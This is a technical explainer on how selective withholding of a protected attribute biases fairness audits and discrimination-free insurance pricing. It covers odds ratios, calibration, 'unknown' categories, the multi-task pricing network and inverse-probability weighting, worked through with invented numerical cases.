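Comparisons between states were less accurate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that in March 2021 the same survey overstated state-level uptake by 16 points, and that its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the official one. The rank correlation was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although it rose to 0.78 by May. An auditor therefore needs a reason to think the errors are similar across the groups being compared.

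### Ratios and odds ratios

Many audits report a ratio of rates instead of a difference. Ratios respond differently to the same withheld answers.

| | Everyone | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in adverse rates, in points | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of adverse rates, B to A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| Ratio of favourable rates, B to A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
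| Odds ratio, B to A | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.23 |

In Case 2, the difference shrinks by 42% while the ratio of adverse rates rises slightly, because selective disclosure multiplies each group's adverse rate by d₁ / P(R = 1 | A = a), a factor that is similar in the two groups (0.53 and 0.56). The ratio of favourable rates moves towards 1 (equality). An auditor using the same disclosed subset could therefore report a disparity slightly larger than the true one, or a smaller one, depending on which ratio they chose.

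The measured odds ratio in Case 2 is exactly right. The odds of an adverse decision are the number of people who received one divided by the number who did not, and selective disclosure multiplies these odds by d₁ / d₀. If that factor is the same in both groups, it cancels in the odds ratio. Medical researchers rely on the same property to estimate odds ratios from studies that recruit people with a disease at a much higher rate than healthy people. In Case 3, d₁ / d₀ is 1 in group A and 0.55 in group B, so the factor does not cancel and the measured odds ratio is wrong.

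Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that rows with missing values in variables such as occupation are usually fairer than complete rows. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* offers the alternative explanation that, in both groups, incomplete rows may contain more people with low rates of favourable outcomes, which could make the disparity smaller. Differences in outcome rates can also make the disparity larger among incomplete rows. In Case 2, it is 5.8 points among disclosers and 17.9 points among withholders, even though the odds ratio is 2.25 in both. A larger or smaller disparity among incomplete rows is therefore weak evidence that the firm treated those people differently.

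### Error rates and calibration

For error rates, the formula applies within a narrower set of people. The error in group a's false-positive rate is

Cov(Ŷ, R | Y = 0, A = a) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

This error is zero if disclosure is unrelated to the prediction among people in the same group with the same true outcome. If Y in Cases 1 to 3 were the true outcome a model tries to predict, and people disclosed at the stated rates regardless of the prediction, the error rates in the disclosed subset would be correct in all three cases.

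A score is calibrated for a group if, among group members who receive the same score, the predicted event happens as often as that score implies. To check this using only people who disclosed their group, an auditor needs disclosure to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same group and score.

In a single group of 4,000 drivers, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Suppose 800 of the drivers make a claim, and an insurer's model flags 480 of them as likely claimants, along with 320 of the 3,200 who make no claim. In the table's third column, 40% of claimants and 80% of other drivers disclose. In the last column, the disclosure rates are 40% for flagged drivers and 80% for unflagged drivers.

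| Measure | All drivers | Disclosure follows the claim | Disclosure follows the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who claim | 20.0% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Claimants flagged (true positives) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| Non-claimants flagged (false positives) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Flagged drivers who claim (calibration) | 60.0% | 42.9% | 60.0% |

The timing of the firm's question helps show which pattern is likely. If drivers answer after the insurer has quoted a price based on the model, disclosure may depend on the prediction, which could bias the measured error rates. If they answer after a claim, disclosure may depend on the outcome, which could bias the measured calibration.

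The next table shows when data from only the people who disclosed the characteristic is enough to estimate each measure. The conditions apply within each group, and disclosure may differ between groups unless stated otherwise.

| Measure | The disclosed subset is enough if |
|---|---|
| Group shares | All groups disclose at the same rate |
| Outcome rates, their differences and ratios | Disclosure is unrelated to the outcome |
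| Odds ratio of outcomes | As above, or the outcome multiplies the disclosure rate by the same factor in every group |
| True-positive and false-positive rates | Disclosure is unrelated to the prediction among people with the same true outcome |
| Calibration | Disclosure is unrelated to the true outcome among people with the same score |
| Overall accuracy | Disclosure is unrelated to whether the prediction was correct |

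A difference or ratio can also come out right by accident, when errors in the two groups offset each other.

### Treating "unknown" as a group

Some analysts put people who withheld in a separate category instead of dropping them. This keeps every record, but the rates for groups A and B still come only from people who disclosed. The new category's rate is easy to misread because it combines both groups. In Case 1, the "unknown" category's adverse rate of 16.3% reflects 120 adverse decisions among 1,200 members of group A and 400 among 2,000 members of group B.

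The "unknown" category causes more trouble when an auditor reports the highest group rate minus the lowest. In Case 2, "unknown" has the highest rate, 32.8%, so the reported disparity becomes 27.5 points. In Case 3, the same calculation gives 11.3 points, which is close to the true 10 only by coincidence, because it compares group A with a mixture of both groups.

A registry of children with arthritis shows how unstable the "missing race" category can be. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) compared the odds of active disease in each racial group with the odds among White patients. The odds ratio for patients with missing race was initially 0.97. After the clinics looked up most of the missing entries, it was 1.39 for the few dozen patients whose race was still missing. Neither figure differed significantly from 1, and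 they describe different sets of patients. One clinic had been missing race for 99% of its patients because its software did not transfer the field, so whether a child was in the "missing" group had depended heavily on where they were treated.

Missing items also tend to occur together. Records showed active disease in only 14% of patients with missing race, compared with 31% of White patients, but half of the patients with missing race had no disease score. Among patients with a score, 28% of those with missing race and 35% of White patients had active disease.

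Coding race as "unknown" is also common when race is only a control variable. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's system, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. The clinical documents gave a usable race for only 920 of 7,166 cases. When they compared the system's errors between women and men while controlling for race, they coded the remaining 87% of cases as "unknown", and the statistical model cannot adjust for race within that category. When they reran the models without the "unknown" cases, the conclusion for sex held, but the ranges for age and socioeconomic status became wider and sometimes crossed the 5-point limit they had set in advance.

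For race itself, they dropped cases where it was not documented. The system erred in 6.7% of cases for non-white patients and 7.3% for White patients, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.8 to 3.7 percentage points. They call this result inconclusive because the sample was small, and limit their conclusions to cases with documented race. Dropping cases could also have distorted the comparison, because thorough clinical notes may be both more likely to mention race and easier for the system to assess. If that link is stronger for one group than the other, the comparison is biased in a way the confidence interval does not reflect.

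### What Zhang and Long proved

In *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, Zhang and Long (2021) gave what they describe as the first theoretical guarantees for fairness estimates based on incomplete data. They studied the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction error, and asked how far an estimate of that difference from complete cases could be from its value for everyone. In their experiments, the group was always recorded, and values were missing only from the model's inputs or the outcome.

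Their first theorem puts an upper limit on the error, which holds with a probability that the analyst chooses. For each group, the limit adds two terms:

distance between the complete cases and the whole group + a term that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n)

The distance measures how differently the data are distributed in the two sets of people, after any weighting of the complete cases, and n is the number of complete cases in the group. Only the second term shrinks as the data grow. Without weighting, the distance is zero if completeness is unrelated to everything else within the group. Case 1 meets this condition, as does one of Zhang and Long's simulations, in which completeness depended only on the group. With 50,000 people in each group, the theorem gave a range of 0 to 0.25 for the true difference, which was about 0.13.

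The second theorem concerns estimates that use the correct weights, and shows that even these carry an error of at least

(1/24) × √(σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

with a probability of at least 7/1440, or about 0.5%. Here σ² is the variance of the weighted prediction errors in a group. This is a weak guarantee, though in simulations the error exceeded the limit about 95% of the time. The formula also shows why small groups matter, since the smaller of n₀ and n₁ tends to dominate the sum.

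Zhang and Long then deleted values from two real datasets. In the first, a model predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be rearrested within two years, and the groups were women and men. The average error in the estimated disparity was 1.2 points when values were missing completely at random, 1.5 points when missingness depended on recorded features, and 5.3 points when it depended on the missing values themselves. Correct weights reduced the 5.3-point error only to 3.8 points. Some of the error probably isn't due to missing data, because Zhang and Long used the same complete cases to train the model and to measure its fairness.

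The second dataset held gene activity and brain measurements for 649 patients. The average error was 0.0029 under MCAR and 0.0038 under both MAR and MNAR, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages. MNAR data therefore produced a much larger average error than MAR data in the first dataset, but not in the second.

The first theorem's reasoning also applies to an audit in which people withhold the attribute. The complete cases are then the members of each group who disclosed it. The weights are harder to estimate, though, because Zhang and Long's weights can depend on the group, and a firm does not know the group of the people who withheld it.

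### Tests on data that later became complete

Deleting values from a complete dataset shows how a chosen pattern of missing data would affect the results, but not which patterns occur in practice. Comparing results before and after collecting the missing values is a more realistic test.

Banschbach and colleagues ran such a test on the arthritis registry. Over six months, six clinics reduced missing race from 29% of 2,359 patients to 2%, mostly by looking it up in hospital records. The odds ratio for active disease in Black patients compared with White patients fell from 1.76 to 1.61. Among patients with a disease score, their counts imply that the difference in rates of active disease fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The conclusion stayed the same, but this is a mild test of withholding because much of the race data was missing for clerical reasons rather than because families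 refused to give it, and many of the patients whose race was recovered still had no disease score to compare.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examines the records of over 5 million patients at more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Because each update is dated, the researchers could calculate a disparity from the race data on file at a given time, then recalculate it after late entries arrived. Delays differed between racial groups and distorted results most for individual states and practices. It was not unusual for a practice's estimated rate of a health outcome to be off by 10 percentage points or more. A national audit could therefore look sound even when the figures for individual branches were badly wrong.

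The delays in that study had several causes, including patients' hesitation, staff who did not ask, and slow data transfers. The comparison leaves out patients whose race never reached the file. If people who firmly refuse to answer differ from those who answer late, the errors in a disclosure audit could be larger or smaller than in that study.

Evidence from COVID-19 data suggests that analyzing only people whose race is recorded can understate disparities. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes a study in which accounting for missing race widened the difference in infection rates between White people and most minority groups. That study used a statistical adjustment instead of recovering the missing entries, so its result depends on the adjustment being right.

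Tomar reports a more reassuring result about which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. When Tomar hid the race and sex labels of some people in US census data, the recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 54%. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods under test and used all of them to measure the disparities, so the experiment does not show that a disparity measured only on people who disclose those characteristics is accurate.

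### Why a larger sample does not help

Bradley and colleagues use a version of the bias formula that separates the roles of sample size and selection. Applied to one group with N members, of whom n disclose, it is

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcome and disclosure, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The error depends on the number of disclosers only through the share of the group that discloses. If a firm doubles its customers and the same kinds of people withhold, the group size N and the number of disclosers n both double, and the error stays the same.

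As the data grow, random error shrinks and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In Case 3, the usual 95% interval for the disparity runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. With a million customers instead of 10,000, it would run from 1.8 to 2.2. Both intervals exclude the true disparity of 10 points, but the narrower one looks far more convincing. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the general rule that, in close races, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if the response share and the correlation stay fixed.

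The damage can also be expressed as the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. When most of a large population is missing, even a weak correlation makes this size tiny. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, was worth a random sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021 for estimating the US vaccination rate. For group B in Case 3, ρ is −0.2 and half the group discloses, so the 2,000 answers are worth a random sample of about 25. With the same pattern of withholding, 200,000 answers would also be worth about 25.

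Raising the disclosure rate may not help either, because the result depends on who the extra disclosers are. Suppose the firm in Case 3 runs a campaign that raises disclosure in group B from 55% to 80% among people without an adverse decision, but leaves it at 30% among people with one. Group B's overall disclosure rate rises from 50% to 70%. Its measured adverse rate falls from 12% to 8.6%, so group B now appears to do better than group A by 1.4 percentage points.

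## How withheld answers distort a pricing model

An insurer may want to prevent postcode and other rating factors from acting as proxies for ethnicity. The correction requires data on customers' ethnicity. If only some customers state theirs, the insurer has to fit the correction on that group, and every customer's price then depends on who chose to answer.

### Three prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define three prices for a customer with rating factors X and protected attribute A, where Y is the amount claimed. The *best-estimate price* uses everything:

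μ(X, A) = E[Y | X, A]

No other price based on the same information has a smaller average squared error, but this one charges two otherwise identical customers differently because of their group. The *unawareness price* leaves the attribute out:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, a) × P(A = a | X)

The sum runs over the groups, and its weights depend on the rating factors, as in the earlier postcode example. The *discrimination-free price* keeps the cost of each group but gives every customer the same weights:

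μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, a) × P*(A = a)

P* is the pricing distribution, usually each group's share of the portfolio. In the postcode example, the groups cost £400 and £600. If the two postcodes are equally large, group B makes up 40% of drivers, and the discrimination-free price is £480 in both postcodes instead of £420 and £540.

Lindholm and colleagues use the example of a small health insurance portfolio in which sex is the protected attribute. Women account for 85% of the exposure (the amount of cover) among smokers, 30% among non-smokers and 45% overall. The table gives claims per unit of exposure.

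| | Women | Men | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The unawareness price for smokers is close to the women's rate because most smokers in this portfolio are women. With fixed weights, smokers still pay more than non-smokers, but the difference shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016.

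Under the "discrimination-free" formula, women would still pay slightly more than men on average (0.192 against 0.185) because more of them smoke. The formula is not designed to equalise average prices. The insurer would also collect slightly too little, enough to cover 110.8 claims when the portfolio produced 112. It could close that gap by raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%.

### Two inputs that missing data can spoil

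The discrimination-free price needs the expected claims of each group at each combination of rating factors, μ(X, a), and the pricing distribution, P*(a). With a hat marking an estimate, the error in the price is

μ̂*(X) − μ*(X) = Σ [μ̂(X, a) − μ(X, a)] × P̂*(a) + Σ μ(X, a) × [P̂*(a) − P*(a)]

The first sum comes from errors in the group costs and the second from errors in the weights. With two groups, the second sum is the error in group B's weight multiplied by the difference in cost between the groups.

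Cases 1 to 3 show both errors. Suppose the adverse outcome is a £1,000 claim and the insurer has no rating factors. Group A then costs £100 per person and group B £200, and the true discrimination-free price is 0.6 × £100 + 0.4 × £200 = £140.

| | Everyone | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of group A | £100 | £100 | £53 | £100 |
| Cost of group B | £200 | £200 | £111 | £120 |
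| Group B's share | 40.0% | 29.4% | 38.7% | 29.4% |
| Price using the disclosers' share | £140 | £129 | £75 | £106 |
| Price using the true share | £140 | £140 | £76 | £108 |

In Case 1, where disclosure depends only on the group, the group costs are right and the error comes entirely from the weights. A reliable outside figure for group B's share would remove that error. In Cases 2 and 3, the group costs are wrong, and knowing the true share barely helps.

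The insurer also has some choice over the weights. Lindholm and colleagues let it use almost any fixed distribution, including one that doesn't depend on its customers' answers. In *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) price with attributes that have had noise deliberately added, and they too regard the group costs as the main difficulty.

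The insurer has a partial safeguard, because it knows the claims of customers who withheld. It would see that a price of £75 doesn't cover claims that average £140, and it could scale up every price until total premiums matched total claims. This would remove the error completely if the model had no rating factors, but with rating factors it corrects only the average price. Customers would still pay the wrong amounts relative to one another unless the error was the same percentage for everyone.

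A wrong weight causes no lasting harm if group B's expected cost is the same multiple of group A's at every combination of rating factors. If that multiple is m and group B's weight is w, the price is μ(X, a) × (1 − w + wm), so changing w multiplies every price by the same factor, which scaling then removes. If the multiple varies, a wrong weight makes some customers pay too much and others too little. For example, if women claim more than men between the ages of 20 and 40 but less after 60, and too few women disclose their sex, customers in their thirties pay too little and customers in their sixties pay too much.

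### When a model fitted on disclosers is right

Group costs fitted on the disclosed subset are right if

Y ⊥ R | (X, A)

Among customers in the same group with the same rating factors, those who disclose their group must have the same average claims as those who withhold it. This is the earlier condition for outcome rates, with the rating factors added.

Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, stress that a regression on complete cases is valid if only the explanatory variables affect who is missing, even if a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* gives the intuition. A regression describes the outcome separately for each combination of explanatory variables. Under this condition,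 the complete records still represent the population within each combination, although some combinations have fewer records.

The condition can be more plausible than MAR. Bartlett and colleagues use a US health survey in which some people did not report how much they drank. They argue that heavy drinking itself probably discourages people from answering, which violates MAR, but that among people who drink the same amount, blood pressure does not affect who answers. If so, a regression of blood pressure on drinking can safely use only the people who answered. The argument is stronger when the explanatory variable comes long before the outcome, as it does for an insurer that asks about ethnicity on the application form.

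An unrecorded trait can still affect both. Suppose half of group B are cautious drivers who cost £150 a year, and the other half are less cautious and cost £250. Their rating factors are identical, but 60% of the cautious drivers disclose and only 20% of the others. The fitted cost of group B is

(0.6 × £150 + 0.2 × £250) / (0.6 + 0.2) = £175

The true cost is £200. If the insurer recorded caution, for instance with a device that tracks braking, and used it as a rating factor, the fitted costs would be £150 and £250, both correct. Recording caution would not help if the insurer left it out of the model. As with MAR, the insurer can seldom tell from the recorded data whether the condition holds.

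If claims do affect disclosure, the resulting bias depends on the type of model. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* sets out when complete-case regression gives the right coefficient for a variable of interest. The table applies these results to a protected attribute in a linear model of claim amounts and a logistic model of whether a customer claims.

| Disclosure depends on | Cost difference between groups (linear) | Odds ratio between groups (logistic) |
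|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| The attribute, with or without rating factors | Right | Right |
| Claims only | Usually wrong | Right |
| Claims and rating factors | Wrong | Right |
| Claims and the attribute | Wrong | Usually wrong |

To set prices, an insurer needs to know the overall level of claims as well as how groups compare. When disclosure depends only on claims, the logistic model's odds ratios are right, but its intercept, which sets the overall level, is wrong. The insurer can reset that level using all its customers' claims. A logistic model of claim frequency is therefore safer than a linear one if the insurer collected the attribute after claims, for example in a survey of existing customers.

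Even when the condition holds, the model has to be flexible enough to fit the true costs. If claims fall with age and then rise again, a straight line fitted mostly to young people who disclosed will slope down and underprice older people. A line fitted to everyone would also be wrong, but with different errors. Selective disclosure therefore changes the errors of a model that is too simple, although it would not bias a correct one.

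The customers who disclose may also include nobody from a particular group at some combination of rating factors. Lindholm and colleagues discuss a rating factor for education with a category for girls' colleges. No men fall into it, so the insurer cannot estimate men's costs there from the data, and the discrimination-free price is undefined unless all the weight goes to women. The insurer could drop the factor, or assume, without being able to check, that the ratio between men's and women's costs is the same there as elsewhere. Withholding can create such a gap even when both groups have customers at that combination, if nobody from one group discloses.

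### A network that also learns from people who withheld

Fitting a pricing model only to customers who disclose the characteristic wastes data, even when the result is unbiased. If 80% of customers withhold it, the insurer ignores all of their claims. In their later paper, Lindholm and colleagues proposed a multi-task network that uses those claims too.

1. One neural network takes the rating factors, but not the attribute, and produces a separate price for each group, μ(X, a) and μ(X, b).
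2. A second network takes the same rating factors and predicts the probability that the customer belongs to each group.
3. The model multiplies each group's price by its probability and adds the results, which gives an unawareness price.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to make the sum of three losses as small as possible.

| Loss term | What it compares | Policies it uses |
|---|---|---|
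| Group-price term | Actual claims and the price for the customer's own group | Disclosed only |
| Membership term | The customer's stated group and the predicted probabilities | Disclosed only |
| Portfolio term | Actual claims and the unawareness price | All |

Customers who withheld their sex still influence the group prices through the portfolio term. Suppose the model gives a 30-year-old smoker an 80% chance of being a woman, and predicts 0.5 claims a year for female smokers of that age and 0.3 for male smokers. The unawareness price is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46 claims a year. If smokers of that age who withheld their sex average 0.5 claims a year, training will push the group prices up. These customers' claims limit which pairs of prices fit, but don't show which of the two prices is too low.

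After training, the insurer combines the group prices, using the pricing distribution as weights. It can take these weights from disclosers or average the predicted membership probabilities over all its policies. A new customer's price then depends only on the rating factors, so they don't have to state their sex or ethnicity to get a quote.

### Results on a synthetic health portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues first tested the network on 100,000 simulated health policies, for which they knew the true prices. Women held 45% of the policies, smokers held 30%, and 80% of the smokers were women. Claims depended on age, smoking and sex, with extra claims for women aged 20 to 40 and men aged 60 and over.

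The comparison was an ordinary network that takes the attribute as an input and trains only on disclosers. The researchers measured each model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For claim counts that follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for how often events occur), with true frequency λ and estimated frequency μ, this is

μ − λ − λ log(μ / λ)

averaged over the portfolio. It is zero only if the two agree for every policy. For a customer with a true frequency of 0.4 claims a year, a divergence of 0.3 thousandths corresponds to a price error of about 4%, and one of 0.9 thousandths to about 7%.

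When every customer's sex was recorded, the ordinary network came slightly closer to the true discrimination-free price, with a divergence of 0.17 thousandths against 0.23 thousandths for the multi-task network. The researchers then deleted the sex of randomly chosen customers, in steps from 10% to 90% of the portfolio. The two networks performed similarly while at least half the customers still had their sex recorded. With fewer than half, the multi-task network did better, and its advantage was large when only 10% or 20% remained. It also did better at 80% deletion after the researchers made both networks smaller, in case the ordinary one was too complex for so little data.

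In another test, the drop-out rate stayed at 70% for most customers but rose to 80% or 90% for smokers aged 45 or under, about 80% of whom were women.

| Drop-out among smokers aged 45 or under | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, divergence in thousandths | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Multi-task network, divergence in thousandths | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women's share among disclosers | 44.3% | 42.4% | 40.3% |
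| Women's share as the multi-task network estimated it | 44.3% | 45.0% | 44.9% |

As more young smokers dropped out, divergence rose by 68% for the ordinary network and by 23% for the multi-task network. The multi-task network also recovered the true share of women almost exactly, while the ordinary network's prices used the share among disclosers, which was too low. The researchers report that the multi-task network would still have performed better with the same biased share.

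The data in this experiment are missing at random (MAR), because the chance of a gap depended only on age and smoking, which the insurer records for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues instead label them "not missing at random" and conclude that their method copes well with that situation. Disclosure was also unrelated to claims once age and smoking were taken into account, so the condition for fitting on disclosers held. The ordinary network probably lost accuracy mainly because it had so few young smokers to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that the multi-task network helps when data are scarce, but it does not test what happens when people withhold because of the attribute itself.

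### Results on real motor policies

The second test used a large insurer's motor policies from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer recorded each policyholder's ethnicity in one of five categories to monitor who was buying its insurance, but did not use it for pricing. One category had 36.5 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other four had between 23.4 and 25.9.

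Ignoring ethnicity produced some proxy discrimination. Averaged over ethnic groups, the unawareness and discrimination-free prices stayed within about 1.5% of the best-estimate price at each age. But for young drivers in the category with the highest claim frequency, the unawareness price differed from the best-estimate price by more than 5%. Removing the proxy effect barely reduced accuracy. The prediction error on policies held back from training was 0.4061 for both the unawareness and the discrimination-free price, compared with 0.4059 for the best-estimate price.

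The researchers then deleted ethnicity at random for 10%, 50% or 90% of policies. On the policies held back from training, the multi-task network predicted claims at least as well as the ordinary one at every deletion rate, and the improvement was largest at 90%. The ordinary network did better on the policies used for training, a sign that it had fitted their random variation.

Nobody knows the true prices for real policies, so the researchers also compared each network's prices with reference prices fitted using every policyholder's ethnicity. The ordinary network was closer to the reference prices when 10% of the ethnicity records were missing, the two were nearly level at 50%, and the multi-task network was much closer at 90%. This comparison may favour the ordinary network, because the reference prices came from a network of the same type.

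Lindholm and colleagues recommend the ordinary network if most customers have disclosed, and the multi-task network if fewer than half have. Their motor results support this advice only for random gaps, because the researchers did not test selective drop-out on the real data.

### When the dearer group withholds more often

An invented portfolio shows what selective withholding does to the multi-task network. Groups A and B are the same size, and the insurer has no rating factors. Each claim costs £1,000. Policyholders average 0.1 claims a year in group A and 0.2 in group B, so their expected annual costs are £100 and £200. Regardless of their claims, 80% of group A and 40% of group B disclose their group. The data are therefore MNAR, and the true discrimination-free price is £150.

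The cost for each group is correct among disclosers, but group B makes up only a third of them (40 of every 120). The price based on disclosers alone is therefore two-thirds of £100 plus one-third of £200, or £133.

The multi-task network learns the same one-third probability, because only disclosers train the membership term. Its portfolio term then compares an unawareness price of £133 with the claims of all customers, which average £150. The error lies in the membership probabilities, but training can also close the gap by raising the group costs, and it mostly does so. Disclosers' claims count twice in the loss, through the group-price term and the portfolio term, while withholders' claims count once. If the membership probabilities stay at the disclosers' values, the fitted price is

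(d × c + m) / (d + 1)

where d is the overall disclosure rate, c is the average cost among disclosers and m is the average cost of all customers. Here this gives (0.6 × £133 + £150) / 1.6 = £144. With the loss function for claim counts that Lindholm and colleagues used, letting the probabilities adjust as well would move them by less than half a percentage point.

| | Truth | Fitted on disclosers | Multi-task loss |
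|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of group A | £100 | £100 | £108 |
| Cost of group B | £200 | £200 | £216 |
| Group B's share | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Discrimination-free price | £150 | £133 | £144 |
| Price after correcting the share to 50% | £150 | £150 | £162 |

The multi-task price is closer to the correct price at first, but only because an error in the costs partly offsets an error in the share. If the insurer later obtains the correct share, the simpler method gives exactly the right price, while the multi-task price is £12 too high.

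With rating factors, the error can also bring back the proxy effect that the method should remove. Suppose group B makes up 10% of drivers in one area and 70% in another of equal size. Costs and disclosure rates are as before, and each group costs the same in both areas. With a weight of 40% on group B, the correct price is £140 in both. But group B's share among disclosers is 5% in the first area and 54% in the second, so the shortfall is much larger in the second. A network flexible enough to fit each area separately would raise the estimated group costs by 2.6% in the first area and 6.9% in the second, giving prices of £144 and £150 even with the correct weight. That £6 gap is small beside the £60 gap between the unawareness prices, but drivers would be paying it because of their area's ethnic mix. Fitting on disclosers would give £140 in both areas.

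MAR alone does not guarantee that the network's prices are correct either. In Case 2, disclosure depends on claims, and the multi-task loss raises the price from £75 to £112, still well short of £140. The membership probabilities are right only if disclosure is unrelated to the attribute among customers with the same rating factors, even when their claims differ. The health experiment met this stricter requirement.

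Bartlett and colleagues offer another way to use withholders' records, which allows disclosure to depend on the attribute. They fit a model of the probability of disclosing, π(X, Y), from the rating factors and claims, which the insurer has for everyone. They then add a term to the equations that determine the regression coefficients:

[R − π(X, Y)] × φ(X, Y)

The analyst chooses the function φ. If the disclosure model is right, this term averages zero for any φ, so it cannot bias the estimated group costs, and a good choice of φ makes them more precise. The method still requires disclosure to be unrelated to claims within each group, given the rating factors. It was designed for conventional regression models, and it does not correct the group shares used as weights. Correcting those shares requires either outside information or an estimate of how often each group discloses.

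### Discounts for disclosure

The multi-task network still needs some customers to disclose the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that an insurer could offer a discount to those who do, but they warn that this will generally produce selection bias and say the problem needs further work.

The effect depends on whom the discount attracts. A percentage discount is worth more to people with high premiums, so they may disclose more often. That need not bias the group costs, because the premium depends on rating factors that the model already includes. Bias is more likely if the discount appeals mainly to people who are careful with money and they also drive more carefully. The model could then underestimate a group's cost, as in the earlier example, where the fitted cost of group B was £175 instead of £200. The insurer could tell customers that their own answer affects their quote only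 through the discount, since the discrimination-free price does not use it. That may reduce withholding by people who expect to pay more if they answer, but it would not make those who respond to a discount typical of their group.

Lindholm and colleagues suggest checking for selection by comparing the group shares among disclosers with an independent estimate for the whole portfolio. As with the benchmark check described earlier, a match would not show that the group costs are right, because careful drivers could be equally overrepresented among disclosers in every group.

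The discount can also create a disparity of its own. Suppose everyone's price is £150 before the discount, people who disclose get £15 off, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B disclose. Group A then pays £138 on average and group B pays £144.

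## Weighting, imputation and inferred group membership

An auditor can correct the disparity measured among people who disclosed their group by using other data about those who withheld it. Weighting makes each discloser stand in for similar people who withheld, and imputation fills in the missing groups. Proxy methods infer everyone's group from surname and address, so they don't depend on who answered the firm's question.

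### Weighting the people who disclosed

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the chance that a person discloses, given what the firm records about them:

π(X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X, Y)

The auditor then works in three steps.

1. Estimate π from the whole file, for example with a logistic regression of disclosure on the recorded data and the outcome.
2. Give each person who disclosed a weight of 1/π.
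3. For each group, divide the total weight of members with an adverse decision by the total weight of all members.

If a quarter of the people who applied by telephone and were refused disclose their group, each person who discloses counts as four people. This gives the right rates when data are missing at random (MAR). Among people with the same records, members of every group then disclose at the same rate π, so dividing the number who disclose in each group by π restores the group's true numbers.

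In Case 2, the disclosure rates are 40% after an adverse decision and 80% otherwise, so the weights are 2.5 and 1.25. Weighting raises group A's recorded adverse decisions from 240 to 600 and its other records from 4,320 to 5,400, which are the true figures. The same weights also recover the true figures for group B, and the measured disparity rises from 5.8 points to the correct 10.

The correction works only because the disclosure model includes the outcome. If the model left out the outcome, everyone in Case 2 would get the same weight and the disparity would stay at 5.8 points. For an audit of error rates, the disclosure model needs to include both the true outcome and the prediction, since disclosure may depend on either.

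The next table applies the same method to all three cases. The disparities come from unrounded rates.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate after an adverse decision | 62.9% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| Disclosure rate after other decisions | 68.8% | 80.0% | 70.7% |
| Weighted adverse rate, group A | 10.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Weighted adverse rate, group B | 21.5% | 20.0% | 15.8% |
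| Disparity before weighting, in points | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Disparity after weighting, in points | 10.6 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Group B's share after weighting (truly 40%) | 29.6% | 40.0% | 29.6% |

In Case 1, weighting makes a correct answer wrong. Adverse decisions are too rare among disclosers (12.9% instead of 14%) because group B is underrepresented. The weights depend only on the outcome, so they can't correct the underrepresentation. They instead raise the overall rate to 14% by giving more weight to adverse decisions in both groups, which makes both groups' rates too high.

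In Case 3, people with an adverse decision get a weight of 1.94 in both groups. The correct weights would be 1.25 in group A, where 80% of people with an adverse decision disclosed, and 3.33 in group B, where 30% did. Weights based only on the outcome also leave the odds ratio unchanged, at 1.23 instead of the true 2.25.

Adding more recorded data to the model helps if those data explain why the groups disclose at different rates. An auditor can partly check this by comparing group B's weighted share with a reliable outside figure. In Cases 1 and 3 the weighted share is 29.6%, so an outside figure of 40% would show that disclosure still depended on the group. As with the earlier benchmark checks, a match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch.

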